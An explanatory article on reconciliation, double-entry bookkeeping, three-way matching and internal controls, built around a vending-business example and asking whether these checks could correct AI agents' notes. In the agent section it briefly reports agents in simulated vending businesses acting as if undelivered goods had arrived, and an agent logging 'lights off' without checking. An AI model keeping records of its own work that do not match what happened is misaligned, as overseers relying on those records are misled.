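# Reconciliation, audits and internal controls: how organisations catch records that no longer match reality, and whether the same checks could correct AI agents

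## Why records drift from reality, and what a check must do

Accountants have long used reconciliation, audits and internal controls to find out whether an organisation's records of its cash, stock, orders and debts are still true. A bookkeeper compares the cash account with the bank statement, a shopkeeper counts the stock on the shelves, and an auditor examines a sample of invoices. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks through software, have the same problem on a smaller scale. They keep notes about the world and act on them, and the notes go wrong in much the same ways as an organisation's records.

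Internal control covers far more than record-keeping. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), the usual reference, defines it as a process that an organisation's board, managers and other staff carry out, "designed to provide reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives" in operations, reporting and compliance. COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint body of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The 2013 text replaced the 1992 original, according to COSO's *Internal Control* page, and COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI still builds on it. COSO deliberately promises only "reasonable" assurance. Its glossary states that no system of control, however good, can guarantee the result, because people misjudge, procedures break down, managers override the rules and colleagues collude.

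For checks on records, it is enough to define an internal control more narrowly, as a procedure inside an organisation that prevents or detects errors and fraud. It need not be elaborate, and COSO accepts that a small firm's system of controls can be informal and still work.

### Acting on records instead of looking

A record is a stored statement about the world, such as a balance in a ledger (the accounts where a business enters its transactions), a stock figure or a line in an AI agent's notes. The ground truth is the state of the world that the record describes, such as the money in the account or the cans on the shelf.

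Organisations act on records because looking is slow and expensive, and sometimes there is nothing to look at. A buyer who must place an order tonight for forty shops cannot visit them all first. A customer's debt can't be seen, so without a record of the sale and the payments so far, nobody could say how much the customer owes. Records also let people who never meet work together. One employee can order goods, another receive them and a third pay the supplier, each relying on what the others wrote down.

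When the world changes, a record stays the same until a person or machine updates it. Drift is the growth of differences between records and ground truth over time, and it can happen without dishonesty or unusual carelessness. Stock counts in shops have found errors in a large share of the records.

For example, a small vending business might start with $500 in the bank, buy 100 cans at $1 each and sell 60 of them at $2 each. The shelf should then hold 40 cans, but it holds 30, and the bank has taken a $5 fee that nobody recorded.

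| | Cash | Cans |
|---|---|---|
| Record at the start | $500 | 0 |
| Record after buying 100 cans at $1 | $400 | 100 |
| Record after selling 60 cans at $2 | $520 | 40 |
| Ground truth | $515 | 30 |

These errors matter once the owner acts on the records. If the owner reorders when the stock record falls to 10, the shelf will already be empty. Paying a supplier $520 because the cash record shows $520 will overdraw the account.

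Neither error shows in the books. The arithmetic is right at every step: 100 cans less 60 leaves 40, and the $120 of takings matches sixty sales at $2. With the remaining cans valued at cost, the books add up to $560, which is the opening $500 plus a profit of $1 on each of the sixty cans sold. The real total is $545. The vending records are therefore consistent with one another but false, because they don't match the ground truth.

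Consistency is still worth testing. The test is easy because it needs only the books, and it catches slips such as a sale that the owner enters under cash but forgets to take out of stock. But it can't catch errors that leave all the records in agreement, such as the fee and the ten missing cans.

### Four ways a record becomes false

Sometimes an event happens and nobody records it. When the bank deducted its fee, the owner did not notice, so the cash record did not change.

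Sometimes a person records the wrong quantity, price, item or account, or enters a sale that never took place. For example, a clerk might enter 100 cans from the order form when the supplier delivered 90.

Timing also causes errors. Suppose the owner adds a delivery to the stock record when ordering it, three days before it arrives. The record is too high for those three days, then becomes correct without anyone changing it. But the owner may have relied on the wrong figure to promise stock to a customer, and that promise still stands.

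Finally, the world can change without anyone seeing it happen. Cans burst or pass their sell-by date, and a thief takes some at night. These changes leave no invoice or receipt, so even a conscientious clerk would have no occasion to record them.

Almost any of these could explain the ten missing cans. The supplier may have delivered only 90, the machine may have dropped two cans for some customers, or somebody may have stolen them. The gap would be ten in each case, so its size doesn't identify the cause.

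Accountants classify the errors in a similar way. COSO says that transaction processing should be complete, accurate and valid. Completeness means that every transaction that occurs is recorded, so missing the bank fee is a completeness failure. Accuracy means that each transaction is recorded at the right amount, in the right account and on time, although COSO notes that some organisations treat lateness as a separate risk. Validity means that every recorded transaction really happened and followed the proper procedure, so an invented sale is a validity failure.

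Theft fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is not a business transaction, so it won't appear in the books however carefully staff process sales and purchases. COSO deals with theft through physical controls, in which staff lock up the assets, count them from time to time and compare the count with the record.

The classification matters because a control that serves one objective may do nothing for another. In COSO's example, a company matches the billing address on each sales order against a file of known customers. This catches orders with wrong details but not approved orders that never reached processing, because there is nothing to match. To find those missing orders, the company has to number its approved orders in sequence and look for gaps.

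### The loop that all the checks share

Bank reconciliations, stock counts and audits differ a good deal in their detail, but a complete check of any kind goes through the same five steps:

1. Obtain independent evidence about the thing that the record describes.
2. Compare the evidence with the record.
3. Explain the difference.
4. Correct the record, if the record is what is wrong.
5. Remove the cause.

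Independent evidence does not share the record's sources of error. The bank's statement is independent evidence of the vending owner's cash, because the bank calculates the balance from its own list of transactions, which includes its fee. If the owner checked the stock by subtracting the sales log from the delivery notes, the answer would be 40 again, whatever was on the shelf, because the stock record came from the same documents. *Internal control objectives*, which the accounting-software firm Sage Intacct provides to its customers, likewise warns that reports from the system cannot help to find an item that nobody entered, and recommends comparing the system with a bank statement, a supplier's statement or data from another system.

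A discrepancy is a difference between a record and other evidence, and it does not show which of them is wrong. Banks make mistakes, and a person counting cans can overlook a row at the back. Changing the stock record as soon as a count comes to 30 could replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

Explanation therefore makes the other steps worth doing. Explaining the cash difference takes a minute, since the statement lists the fee. Explaining the difference in cans may take an afternoon, and the right response depends on what the owner finds. If the supplier delivered 90, the owner should claim $10 back. If a thief took ten, the business needs a better lock. If ten cans are still in the van, the owner only needs to put them on the shelf.

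COSO describes reconciliation as comparing data and, where they differ, acting to bring them into agreement. Read literally, this would allow a clerk to make two figures agree by typing one over the other. The framework's account of supervision partly addresses this. A supervisor may check only that the clerk has completed the reconciliation spreadsheet, or may check whether the clerk followed up each difference and corrected or explained it. Only the more detailed review would reveal that a clerk had made the figures match without finding out why they differed.

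Once the owner has entered the fee, the cash record correctly shows $515. It will be wrong again next month if the bank charges the fee again and the owner's habits stay the same. The owner might prevent this by entering the fee in advance as a regular cost, or by moving to an account without one. A business that corrects errors without removing their causes has to keep finding the same ones.

In the United States, *15 USC 78m* (as published by Justia) requires companies with registered securities to have controls that give reasonable assurance that they compare their recorded assets "with the existing assets at reasonable intervals" and take appropriate action on any differences. The statute also requires them to keep books that reflect transactions accurately and fairly, so Congress evidently thought that companies with careful bookkeeping should still check the assets themselves. It did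 not specify a reasonable interval, which will be different for a business whose stock turns over daily than for one that owns a few buildings.

### Preventing errors and detecting them

COSO defines a preventive control as one meant to avoid an unintended event when it would first occur, and a detective control as one meant to discover the event after the initial processing but before the larger objective has concluded. In the vending business, a machine that releases a can only after payment is a preventive control, and a weekly count of the shelf is a detective one. Larger firms can use software as a preventive control on invoices. It compares the unit price on each invoice with the price on the purchase order, approves invoices within a set tolerance and holds back the rest for someone to investigate before the firm pays.

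Prevention spares a business both the loss and the work of tracing it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which federal managers follow, gives priority to preventive controls. But preventive controls on records work at the point where somebody enters or approves something, so they miss events that never pass through that point, such as a burst can or an unnoticed fee. Locks and good packaging reduce such losses, but only a later comparison of the records with reality can show how many still occur.

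A detective control has to find an error before someone relies on the record. A count that finds the ten missing cans on Friday comes too late for the order the owner placed on Thursday. According to COSO, the critical part of both kinds of control is the action that corrects or avoids the unintended result.

Controls also differ in precision. In another of COSO's examples, a purchasing manager reviews every purchase above $1 million, which limits the damage that one error can do but misses errors in smaller purchases. An automated comparison of all purchase orders with the price list covers every transaction. The vending owner faces the same choice. If the owner compares only payments above $10 with the bank's list, the comparison will miss the $5 fee, and if the bank charges it monthly, the cash record will be $60 too high after a year. Comparing the two balances would expose the fee in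 the first month, because a balance includes the effect of every earlier error. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the owner forgets to record both a $5 fee and a $5 deposit, the balance will still be correct.

### AI agents and their notes

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using software tools, which are functions that let it send an email, look up a bank balance or place an order. At each turn the model receives text, chooses an action and gets the result back as more text. Everything it receives at one turn has to fit into its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. A job that lasts for weeks can produce more text than that, so the surrounding software drops or summarises older material, and the agent saves what it may need as notes in a file or database to reread later.

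Those notes are records in the same sense as the vending owner's stock figure. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the errors that agents make, gives a formal model of an agent that cannot observe the true state of the world directly. The agent receives partial observations, keeps a "belief state" and plans from that. Its new memory depends on its old memory, its latest action and its latest observation, so its notes can track the true state only as far as the agent observes it. The survey gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails because of a network delay or a system error. An agent that sends the command and writes "lights off" without looking will make a false record one time in ten. Summaries can also lose details, and a supplier can raise a price after the agent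 has noted the old one, leaving the agent with a stale belief, which was true when formed but is now false. Lin and colleagues call it a "memorization hallucination" when an agent assumes its memory is accurate without validating it.

Businesses already use AI agents to check records. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026), guidance commissioned by COSO, describes agents that collect ledger data, run reconciliations, assign follow-up tasks and assemble the results for review. It tells organisations to treat the output of generative AI as "claims requiring validation", as an auditor treats a ledger. An agent's notes about its own work need the same caution, since agents in simulated vending businesses have acted as if deliveries had arrived when they had not yet done so. An agent with access to the bank account can look up the balance in seconds, but it can't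 check the stock on a shelf unless a person counts the cans or a sensor reports them. Until then it relies on its stock record, as the owner does.

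## Double-entry bookkeeping: checking the record against itself

Double-entry bookkeeping provides a way to check the books for consistency. The bookkeeper enters each transaction in at least two accounts, in a way that keeps two totals equal. If the totals later differ, there is a mistake somewhere in the books.

### Debits, credits and the accounting equation

Every account has a left side and a right side. A debit is simply an entry on the left, and a credit is an entry on the right. Each transaction needs at least one debit and at least one credit. The most important rule, given in *3.5 Use Journal Entries to Record Transactions and Post to T-Accounts* from OpenStax's free accounting textbook, is that the debits and credits must have the same total dollar value.

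Whether a debit raises or lowers an account depends on what the account measures. The starting point is the accounting equation:

assets = liabilities + equity

Assets are what the business owns, liabilities are what it owes to others, and equity is what remains for the owner. In a business whose owner has taken nothing out, equity is the capital the owner put in, plus sales, less expenses. Moving the expenses to the other side gives:

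assets + expenses = liabilities + capital + sales

Accounts on the left of this equation rise with a debit, and accounts on the right rise with a credit. Penn State's *1.4 Rules of Debit (DR) and Credit (CR)* gives the same rule and adds payments to the owners on the left. Bank statements can confuse beginners because they are written from the bank's side. The bank owes its customer the money deposited, so it records a deposit as a credit, while the customer records it as a debit to cash.

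The vending business needs four entries:

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner puts $500 into the business | Cash $500 | Capital $500 |
| The owner buys 100 cans at $1 | Stock $100 | Cash $100 |
| Customers buy 60 cans at $2 | Cash $120 | Sales $120 |
| The 60 cans leave the stock, at cost | Cost of sales $60 | Stock $60 |

The sale takes two entries because money comes in and cans go out, at different values. Cash has now risen by $500 and $120 and fallen by $100, which leaves a debit balance of $520. The owner works out the other balances in the same way and lists them all in two columns. This list is the trial balance:

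| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $520 | |
| Stock | $40 | |
| Cost of sales | $60 | |
| Capital | | $500 |
| Sales | | $120 |
| Total | $620 | $620 |

The columns agree because every entry added the same amount to the debits as to the credits. They will still agree after any number of entries, provided that each one follows this rule. The $620 total has no meaning of its own. It isn't what the business is worth, since the debit column includes the cost of cans already sold.

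### Errors that break the balance

If the owner enters the $120 takings in Cash and forgets Sales, the debits come to $620 and the credits to $500. If the owner enters $120 in Cash and $102 in Sales, the totals are $620 and $602. Either way, the trial balance shows that there is an error, but not which entry contains it.

To find the error, OpenStax's *3.6 Prepare a Trial Balance* recommends dividing the difference by two and looking for an account with that balance. If the owner lists the $60 cost of sales in the credit column by mistake, the debits fall to $560 and the credits rise to $680. The difference is $120, twice the misplaced amount, because the $60 is missing from the debits and has been wrongly added to the credits.

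The other test is to divide the difference by nine. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes a number by a multiple of nine, because (10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b). The difference between $620 and $602 is $18, which suggests that somebody has swapped two digits. But one whole number in nine is a multiple of nine, so this is only a hint. When neither test works, the bookkeeper has to go back through the entries one step at a time.

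Accounting software now does much of this work. *Suspense accounts and error correction*, a student guide from the accountancy body ACCA, notes that a computerised system is unlikely to accept an entry with only one side. A bookkeeper who doesn't know where the other side belongs can put it in a suspense account, which holds an amount until someone finds its proper place. In the guide's example, a business pays $32 in cash for repairs but the receipt shows $23. The bookkeeper debits repairs with $23 and suspense with $9. The supplier may have swapped the digits, the business may have paid too much, or the receipt may have left out $9 of sales tax. The books now balance, and the $9 in suspense marks a difference that someone still has to explain. Moving it to an expense account just to clear it would be a forced entry.

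A trial balance from modern software is weaker evidence than one that a clerk added up by hand. The clerk's totals could easily have disagreed, so their agreement was evidence of accurate bookkeeping. Software that rejects unequal entries will produce equal totals almost whatever the user types.

### Errors that leave it intact

The trial balance tests only whether debits equal credits. An error that changes both by the same amount, or changes neither, will pass:

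| Error | Example from the vending business | Both totals |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The owner never enters the $5 bank fee | $620 |
| Wrong account | The owner credits the $120 takings to Capital instead of Sales | $620 |
| Wrong amount on both sides | The owner enters the takings as $210 | $710 |
| Reversed sides | The owner debits Sales and credits Cash with the $120 | $500 |
| Errors that cancel | The owner adds up Cash $10 too low and Stock $10 too high | $620 |
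| Invented transaction | The owner enters a credit sale of ten cans that never took place | $640 |

*3.4 Verification of accounting records*, from the English examination board AQA, lists the first five as errors that a trial balance does not reveal. They can seriously distort the accounts. If the takings are recorded in Capital, the business appears to have lost $60 when it made a profit of $60. If the debit and credit are swapped, Cash shows $280. An attentive bookkeeper might notice that Sales has a debit balance, which it normally should not, but the totals still match.

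The invented sale is worse because it makes the books look better. The owner debits a customer's account with $20 and moves $10 from Stock to Cost of sales. The stock record falls to 30 cans, which matches the shelf, so a count would find no discrepancy. The false figure is now the $20 that a non-existent customer owes. OpenStax's chapter on the trial balance uses Enron, the American energy company that reported fictitious revenues, as its cautionary case.

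The two errors from the start of the running example also pass. To record the bank fee, the owner would debit $5 to Bank charges and credit $5 to Cash. To record the missing cans, assuming they are lost, the owner would debit $10 to Stock losses and credit $10 to Stock. The debit column would then add up to 515 + 30 + 60 + 5 + 10, which is still $620, and the credit column would not change, so the totals are the same whether or not the owner corrects the errors.

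An experiment with language models suggests how many wrong entries can pass such checks. Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages*, asked five small models to invent a business event and write the matching entry in Beancount, a plain-text accounting language. Beancount's compiler, the program that processes the entries, rejects any that don't sum to zero or that name unknown accounts. Of 300 samples, 120 contained no transaction, 53 named an unknown account and 70 did not balance. The compiler accepted the remaining 57. It had worked properly, but experts who read those entries found that 32, more than half, were nonsensical or did not match the event. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rate is weak evidence about current ones.

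### Control accounts

A ledger can contain a second check of the same kind. A business with two hundred customers who buy on credit needs to know what each one owes, but two hundred accounts would make the main ledger unwieldy. It therefore keeps the individual accounts in a separate subsidiary ledger and records their total in the main ledger, in a single account called the control account. CliffsNotes' *Subsidiary Ledgers* explains that entering an amount in both places does not upset the trial balance, because the subsidiary accounts are not part of the main ledger.

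The individual balances must add up to the control account's balance. In an example from OpenStax's *7.4 Prepare a Subsidiary Ledger*, the control account shows that customers owe a shop $2,989, so the customers' balances must also total $2,989. If they don't, someone has to find and fix the error.

The vending owner could do this with stock. Suppose the Stock account shows $40 and a separate list shows 25 colas and 15 lemonades, all at $1. If the owner enters the sale of five colas in the Stock account but forgets the list, the two will differ by $5. The trial balance would have missed this error because it doesn't include the list. Comparing the account with the list won't reveal an error if the owner enters a cola as a lemonade or leaves a sale out of both. It also won't reveal the ten missing cans, because neither figure comes from counting the cans on the shelf.

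The comparison is a better check when the two figures are produced independently. When one clerk kept the customers' accounts and another kept the control account from monthly totals, comparing them could reveal either clerk's mistakes. If software posts a single entry to both, the figures will agree even if the entry is wrong. A difference would then suggest a fault in the software or that someone had changed one of the figures directly.

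### Correcting without erasing

A bookkeeper who finds an error usually leaves the wrong entry in place and adds new ones. Suppose the owner has entered the $120 takings as $210. A reversing entry cancels the mistake by debiting Sales and crediting Cash with $210, and another entry records the sale at $120. The Cash balance is then $520, as it should be. The ledger now contains three entries for one day's takings, each with a date and a short explanation.

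An entry made on the wrong side of an account must be corrected by twice its amount. ACCA gives the example of a bookkeeper who records $8,980 of returned goods as a sale. This increases the customers' recorded debts by $8,980 when they should have fallen by $8,980, so the correction has to reduce them by $17,960. Students often remove the false sale but forget to record the return.

Erasing would be quicker, but it would hide what happened. If the owner ordered extra stock because Cash stood at $610, only the old figure explains the order. Erasing also makes theft easier. An employee who pockets $20 of takings could delete both sides of the sale, and the books would still balance, as if nobody had ever entered it. A reversing entry leaves the original sale in view, so anybody who reads the ledger can ask why the employee cancelled it.

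*The correction of double entry bookkeeping errors in the late 14th century* (2019) reports that accountants of the time detected errors and devised ways to correct them that kept the overall result fair. This challenges the view that they simply put any difference into the profit and loss account to make the books balance. Once the books balanced, they did not think the accuracy of individual accounts was important.

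### Italian bankers and Pacioli

Double entry is older still, and Sangster (2025), in *The emergence of double entry bookkeeping*, traces it to moneychanger-bankers in northern Italy in the twelfth century. Good coins were scarce, so trade ran on credit, and the bankers needed records of debts that would serve as evidence under several legal systems. Sangster found double entries in a ledger that Florentine bankers kept in 1211. By the end of the thirteenth century, the method covered all the accounts of a business.

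In *The Genesis of Double Entry Bookkeeping* (2016), Sangster had already argued that the method began in a bank, probably in Florence. In that account, the city's bankers adopted it because they had to answer to their guild, and the new format let them show who owed what and check that the entries were complete and accurate. Double entry could not, however, reveal a transfer that nobody had entered.

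The Franciscan friar and mathematician Luca Pacioli often gets the credit for inventing double entry. His *Summa de arithmetica* of 1494 contains the first printed explanation of it, according to the National Library of Scotland. But Pacioli said he was only recording current practice, which he called "the method of Venice". The library considers those pages the most influential work in European accounting history. Yamey (2010), in *Market for Luca Pacioli's Summa de Arithmetica*, doubts that they were much use to merchants at the time, either as a reference or as a textbook for their sons.

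### Can language models check the figures?

Company accounts contain many figures that ought to agree. Net income, for instance, appears in both the income statement and the cash flow statement. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models can find figures that don't agree. Panda extracted a simplified balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement from each of the annual reports of 43 large American companies. A program then made copies and changed one figure in each, usually by between 0.5 and 20 per cent. The main comparison used 105 sets of statements, 43 without an error and 62 with one. Each model received the figures and a list of checks to work through, and had to decide whether the set contained an error.

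| System | Errors found (of 62) | False alarms (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 32 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 43 |

The seven models in the last row found every error only because they reported an error in every set, so their answers are useless. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had correctly identified a difference between figures, but the difference was not an error. For Cisco, the model added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and flagged a mismatch with the $35.0 billion listed as total current assets. The simplified statement left out the items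 that made up the other $16.8 billion.

The instructions were partly at fault, because the list of checks asked whether those three items equalled total current assets. Panda wrote a better version, which warns that some items may be missing, but did not run it across the models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which model is best. Panda ran the tests in March and May 2026, once per model. With only 43 clean sets, even Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 8 per cent. Panda used Claude to help with the code, analysis and writing, and declares no affiliation with its maker, Anthropic.

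Claude Sonnet 4 also had some accidental help. The program that inserted the errors often left decimals in the wrong figures, such as $534.66 million in a statement otherwise in whole millions, and the model cited these decimals in some of its explanations. When Panda rounded the wrong figures, the model found 49 of the 62 errors, still with no false alarms.

The fixed rules covered fifteen relationships and missed errors that fell outside them. On the full collection of 1,942 errors, they caught every mismatch between one statement and another, but only 31 per cent of the errors in sums within a statement and 14 per cent of those in comparisons with the year before. At the strictest setting, the size of an error made almost no difference. If no rule covered a figure, the rules were as likely to miss an error of 20 per cent as one of half a per cent. Panda then doubled the number of rules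 to thirty. The larger set caught all the errors but also flagged every clean set of statements, because some of the new rules assumed that the simplified statements were complete.

In 119 of the 1,942 cases, the wrong figure did not appear in the text a model would receive. Panda reasonably left these cases out of the models' scores, because a model cannot judge a figure it has not seen.

A checker with a perfect score on Panda's test would be useful for catching many slips in typing, copying and adding up. If it reported a mismatch between figures that should agree, at least one of them would be wrong. Finding no mismatch would mean much less, because Panda counted statements as clean if their main figures agreed with one another, without comparing them with any company's bank account or warehouse. Panda also points out that real fraud usually changes several figures together to keep them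 consistent, whereas the test changes one at random.

Letting the checker decline to answer can reduce false alarms. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that checks a language model's financial claims against company filings. The system accepts or rejects each claim, or abstains if it cannot establish the facts and calculation behind the claim. A logic solver makes the final comparison, but its result is reliable only if the facts it receives are true. Such a system could check the vending owner's ledger and correctly confirm that the cash entries add up to $520, even though the bank account holds $515.

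## Bank reconciliation and matching: comparing two parties' records

A ledger can be internally consistent and still record the bank account incorrectly, so a business also compares its records with another party's. In a bank reconciliation, the owner checks the books against the bank statement and explains every item that appears in only one of them.

### Working through a statement

Suppose the vending owner paid for the 100 cans with an $80 bank transfer and a $20 cheque, and deposited the $120 of takings in two amounts, $90 and $30. At the end of the month the books show $520 and the bank statement shows $505.

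| Item | Books | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's capital | +$500 | +$500 |
| Transfer to the supplier | −$80 | −$80 |
| First deposit of takings | +$90 | +$90 |
| Cheque to the supplier | −$20 | |
| Second deposit of takings | +$30 | |
| Bank fee | | −$5 |
| Balance | $520 | $505 |

The owner ticks off the three items that appear on both lists, which leaves three to explain. The supplier has not yet paid in the cheque. The owner made the second deposit on the last evening of the month, and the bank had not credited it when it drew up the statement. The bank took the fee without the owner noticing. The owner now adjusts each balance for whatever is missing from it:

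| Bank side | | Books side | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on the statement | $505 | Balance in the Cash account | $520 |
| Add the deposit not yet credited | +$30 | Subtract the unrecorded fee | −$5 |
| Subtract the cheque not yet cleared | −$20 | | |
| Adjusted balance | $515 | Adjusted balance | $515 |

Both sides come to $515, the amount the account will hold once the cheque and the deposit have gone through. The statement was therefore no more accurate than the books. If the owner had trusted the bank and changed the cash record from $520 to $505, it would have gone from $5 too high to $10 too low.

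The two balances differ by $15, which is the $30 deposit, less the $20 cheque, plus the $5 fee. No single item is worth $15, so an owner who compared only the balances could search for a long time. Going through the items also exposes errors that cancel out in the balance, because the bank lists each transaction separately.

### Timing differences and their age

The cheque and the second deposit are timing differences, which exist only because two parties record the same event on different dates. They need no entry because both are already in the books at the right amounts. If the owner entered the $30 again to match the bank statement, Cash would be $30 too high once the bank had recorded both items.

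The fee is different because waiting won't resolve the mismatch, so the owner has to enter it in the books. An item that appears only on the bank's list usually needs an entry, unless the bank has made a mistake. If the bank had accidentally charged the fee twice, the owner should ask for the second $5 back instead of recording it as a cost.

Someone who calls an item a timing difference is predicting that it will soon appear on the other list. The $30 deposit should be among the first items on next month's statement. If it is still missing after three weeks, the bank may have credited another customer's account, or the person carrying the money may never have reached the bank. An employee who stole the $30 could keep listing it as a deposit in transit, and each month's reconciliation would still balance. The reviewer should therefore check both how old the unmatched items are and whether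 the two adjusted balances agree.

Old cheques need the same attention. If the $20 cheque is still in the owner's desk, the business has $20 more in the bank than its books show, but it still owes the supplier $20. Profit is unaffected, so nothing in the accounts looks odd until the supplier complains.

Even a perfect reconciliation misses some errors. If an employee pockets $20 of takings before anyone records or banks them, neither list contains the money. A forged bank statement would also defeat the comparison, and two colluding firms can keep matching records of a sham trade.

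### Matching as a search

The owner can match six items by eye, but a company with thousands of payments a day needs software. The software usually works in stages, starting with the strictest test.

1. It pairs entries with the same amount, date and reference, such as an invoice number that the customer quoted with the payment.
2. Among the entries that are left, it allows small differences. The dates may be three days apart, for instance, because banks take time to process payments, or the amounts may differ by a few cents.
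3. It then looks for groups, since a customer may settle three invoices with one transfer.

The last stage handles payments that don't match any single invoice. The software looks for a set of invoices that adds up to the payment, which mathematicians call the subset-sum problem. This is difficult because there are so many possible sets. *Solving Subset Sum Problems using Quantum Inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2022), which applies the problem to auditing, notes that a list of n numbers has 2ⁿ possible subsets. Twenty unpaid invoices have about a million subsets, and forty have about a trillion.

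Reconciliation can be harder still, because several payments may correspond to several invoices. Wu, Torres and colleagues (2025), in *The Subset Sum Matching Problem*, set out this general version for the bank J.P. Morgan. The program receives two lists of amounts and a tolerance, ε. A group from one list matches a group from the other if

|total of the first group − total of the second group| ≤ ε

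Each entry can belong to at most one match. The program tries to match as many entries as possible while keeping the groups small. Even deciding whether a single match exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly as the lists grow.

Matching amounts of money is easier than the general case because the amounts are whole numbers of cents. A technique called dynamic programming takes advantage of this by keeping a table of possible totals instead of listing every subset. Invoices of $10 and $14 can make totals of $10, $14 and $24. A third invoice, for $16, adds $16, $26, $30 and $40. Subsets with the same total share one entry in the table, so the table grows much more slowly than the number of subsets.

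Wu and colleagues tested the technique on lists of random numbers between −100 and 100. With 100 numbers on each list and a tolerance of 1, it took about three seconds on average. An exhaustive search did not finish within 90 seconds even with 30 numbers on each list. A third program, which searched for the best possible set of matches, ran out of time on all but the smallest problems. The fast method does not guarantee the best set, because it accepts one match, removes those entries and then looks for another. A wrong match early on can use up entries that belong elsewhere.

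Their experiment tested speed and coverage, but the results also show how easily amounts match by chance. The numbers were random, so the entries on one list had no real connection with those on the other. Yet with 100 numbers on each list and a tolerance of 1, the fast method must have matched at least 155 of the 200 on average. (The average score was 233. The score is the number of matched entries plus the number of matches, and every match uses at least two entries.) With a tolerance of only 0.0001, it still matched at least 139. In a real reconciliation, all of these would be false matches, in which the totals agree but the entries do not belong together.

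Shorter lists and tighter tolerances help. With ten numbers on each list, the average score fell from 19.1 at a tolerance of 1 to 5.4 at 0.0001, and to zero when the totals had to agree exactly. But bookkeepers cannot rely on exact agreement, because real amounts are not spread as finely as these random numbers. Twenty invoices that add up to $1,000 have about 1,050,000 subsets but only 100,001 possible totals, from $0 to $1,000 in one-cent steps, so on average about ten sets of invoices share each total.

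A false match needs only four invoices. Suppose the vending business starts to supply two offices on credit, at $2 a can:

| Invoice | Customer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law firm | $10 |
| 2 | Law firm | $20 |
| 3 | Architect | $14 |
| 4 | Architect | $16 |

The architect pays $30 without quoting an invoice number. Invoices 3 and 4 add up to $30, but so do invoices 1 and 2. If the software works down the list and accepts the first combination that fits, it will mark the law firm's invoices as paid.

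The owner then sends the architect a reminder for a bill the architect has paid, and stops asking the law firm for money it owes. The bank reconciliation shows no discrepancy, because $30 did arrive. The total that customers owe is also right, at $30, so the control account agrees with the customers' accounts. The owner will probably first learn of the error when the architect complains.

Checking the payer's name would have prevented this, since only two of the four invoices are the architect's. Wu and colleagues chose to use only the amounts, and suggest combining their method with others that compare transaction descriptions. Software can also help by checking whether a second combination fits and, if one does, passing the payment to a person. A language model that closes the books also needs to be able to pass such payments to a person, because the amounts alone don't show which combination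 is right.

Wide tolerances can also hide small losses that add up. If the software ignores differences of up to $1, a hundred customers can each underpay by 90 cents, and the business will lose $90 without a single unmatched item. The owner can limit this by recording all accepted differences in a separate account and watching its total.

### Order, delivery note and invoice

A bank statement shows that the owner paid a supplier $100, but not whether the owner should have paid. Before paying, businesses check whether they should by comparing three documents, a process accountants call a three-way match. The purchase order shows what the business ordered and at what price, the delivery note shows what arrived, and the invoice shows what the supplier is charging.

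| Comparison | What it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and delivery note | Short deliveries, surplus goods and goods that nobody ordered | The owner ordered 100 cans and 90 arrived |
| Delivery note and invoice | Charges for goods that did not arrive | 90 cans arrived and the supplier charged for 100 |
| Purchase order and invoice | Prices or charges that the business did not agree to | The agreed price was $1 a can and the supplier charged $1.20 |

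An owner who leaves out any of the documents can miss an error. Suppose the supplier delivers 90 cans and sends an invoice for 100 at $1 each. The order and the invoice match, so an owner who compares only those two will pay $10 too much. If the supplier delivers all 100 but charges $1.20 each, the delivery note won't reveal the overcharge, because it usually lists quantities without prices. The owner would need the order to see that the $120 invoice is $20 too high.

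The match depends on somebody counting the cans at the door. The supplier normally writes the delivery note, and if the owner signs for 100 without looking, all three documents will show 100 while the shelf holds 90. The note becomes independent evidence only when the person receiving the goods counts them and writes down the result. Such a count would have shown at once whether the supplier was responsible for the ten missing cans, but it would not have detected cans that burst or disappeared later.

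The software must also mark each order once the business has paid for it. Otherwise a second copy of the invoice will match the same order and delivery note, and the business will pay twice.

### Synapse and its partner banks

The failure of Synapse Financial Technologies in 2024 shows what can happen when two parties' records disagree and nobody resolves the difference. Synapse was an American software company that connected savings and payment apps, such as Yotta and Juno, with banks. The apps dealt with the customers and the banks held the money. Most of it was in pooled accounts at four banks, according to the court-appointed bankruptcy trustee's June 2024 report, published by the law firm Cravath (2024).

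A bank could see how much a pooled account held, but it needed Synapse's ledger to know how much belonged to each customer. The customers' balances should have added up to the money in the accounts, much as the balances in a subsidiary ledger should add up to the control account.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Synapse for failing to keep adequate records and to make sure they matched its partner banks' records. The CFPB's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) alleges that Synapse and its longest-standing partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, both knew by September 2023 at the latest that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. Each company blamed the other for the shortfall.

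In October 2023, with the dispute unresolved, Synapse began moving many customers' money to other banks through a subsidiary. Evolve still processed these customers' card payments and incoming transfers, while another bank, Lineage, sent their outgoing transfers. Tracking one customer's money now required records from several institutions, which Synapse was responsible for combining.

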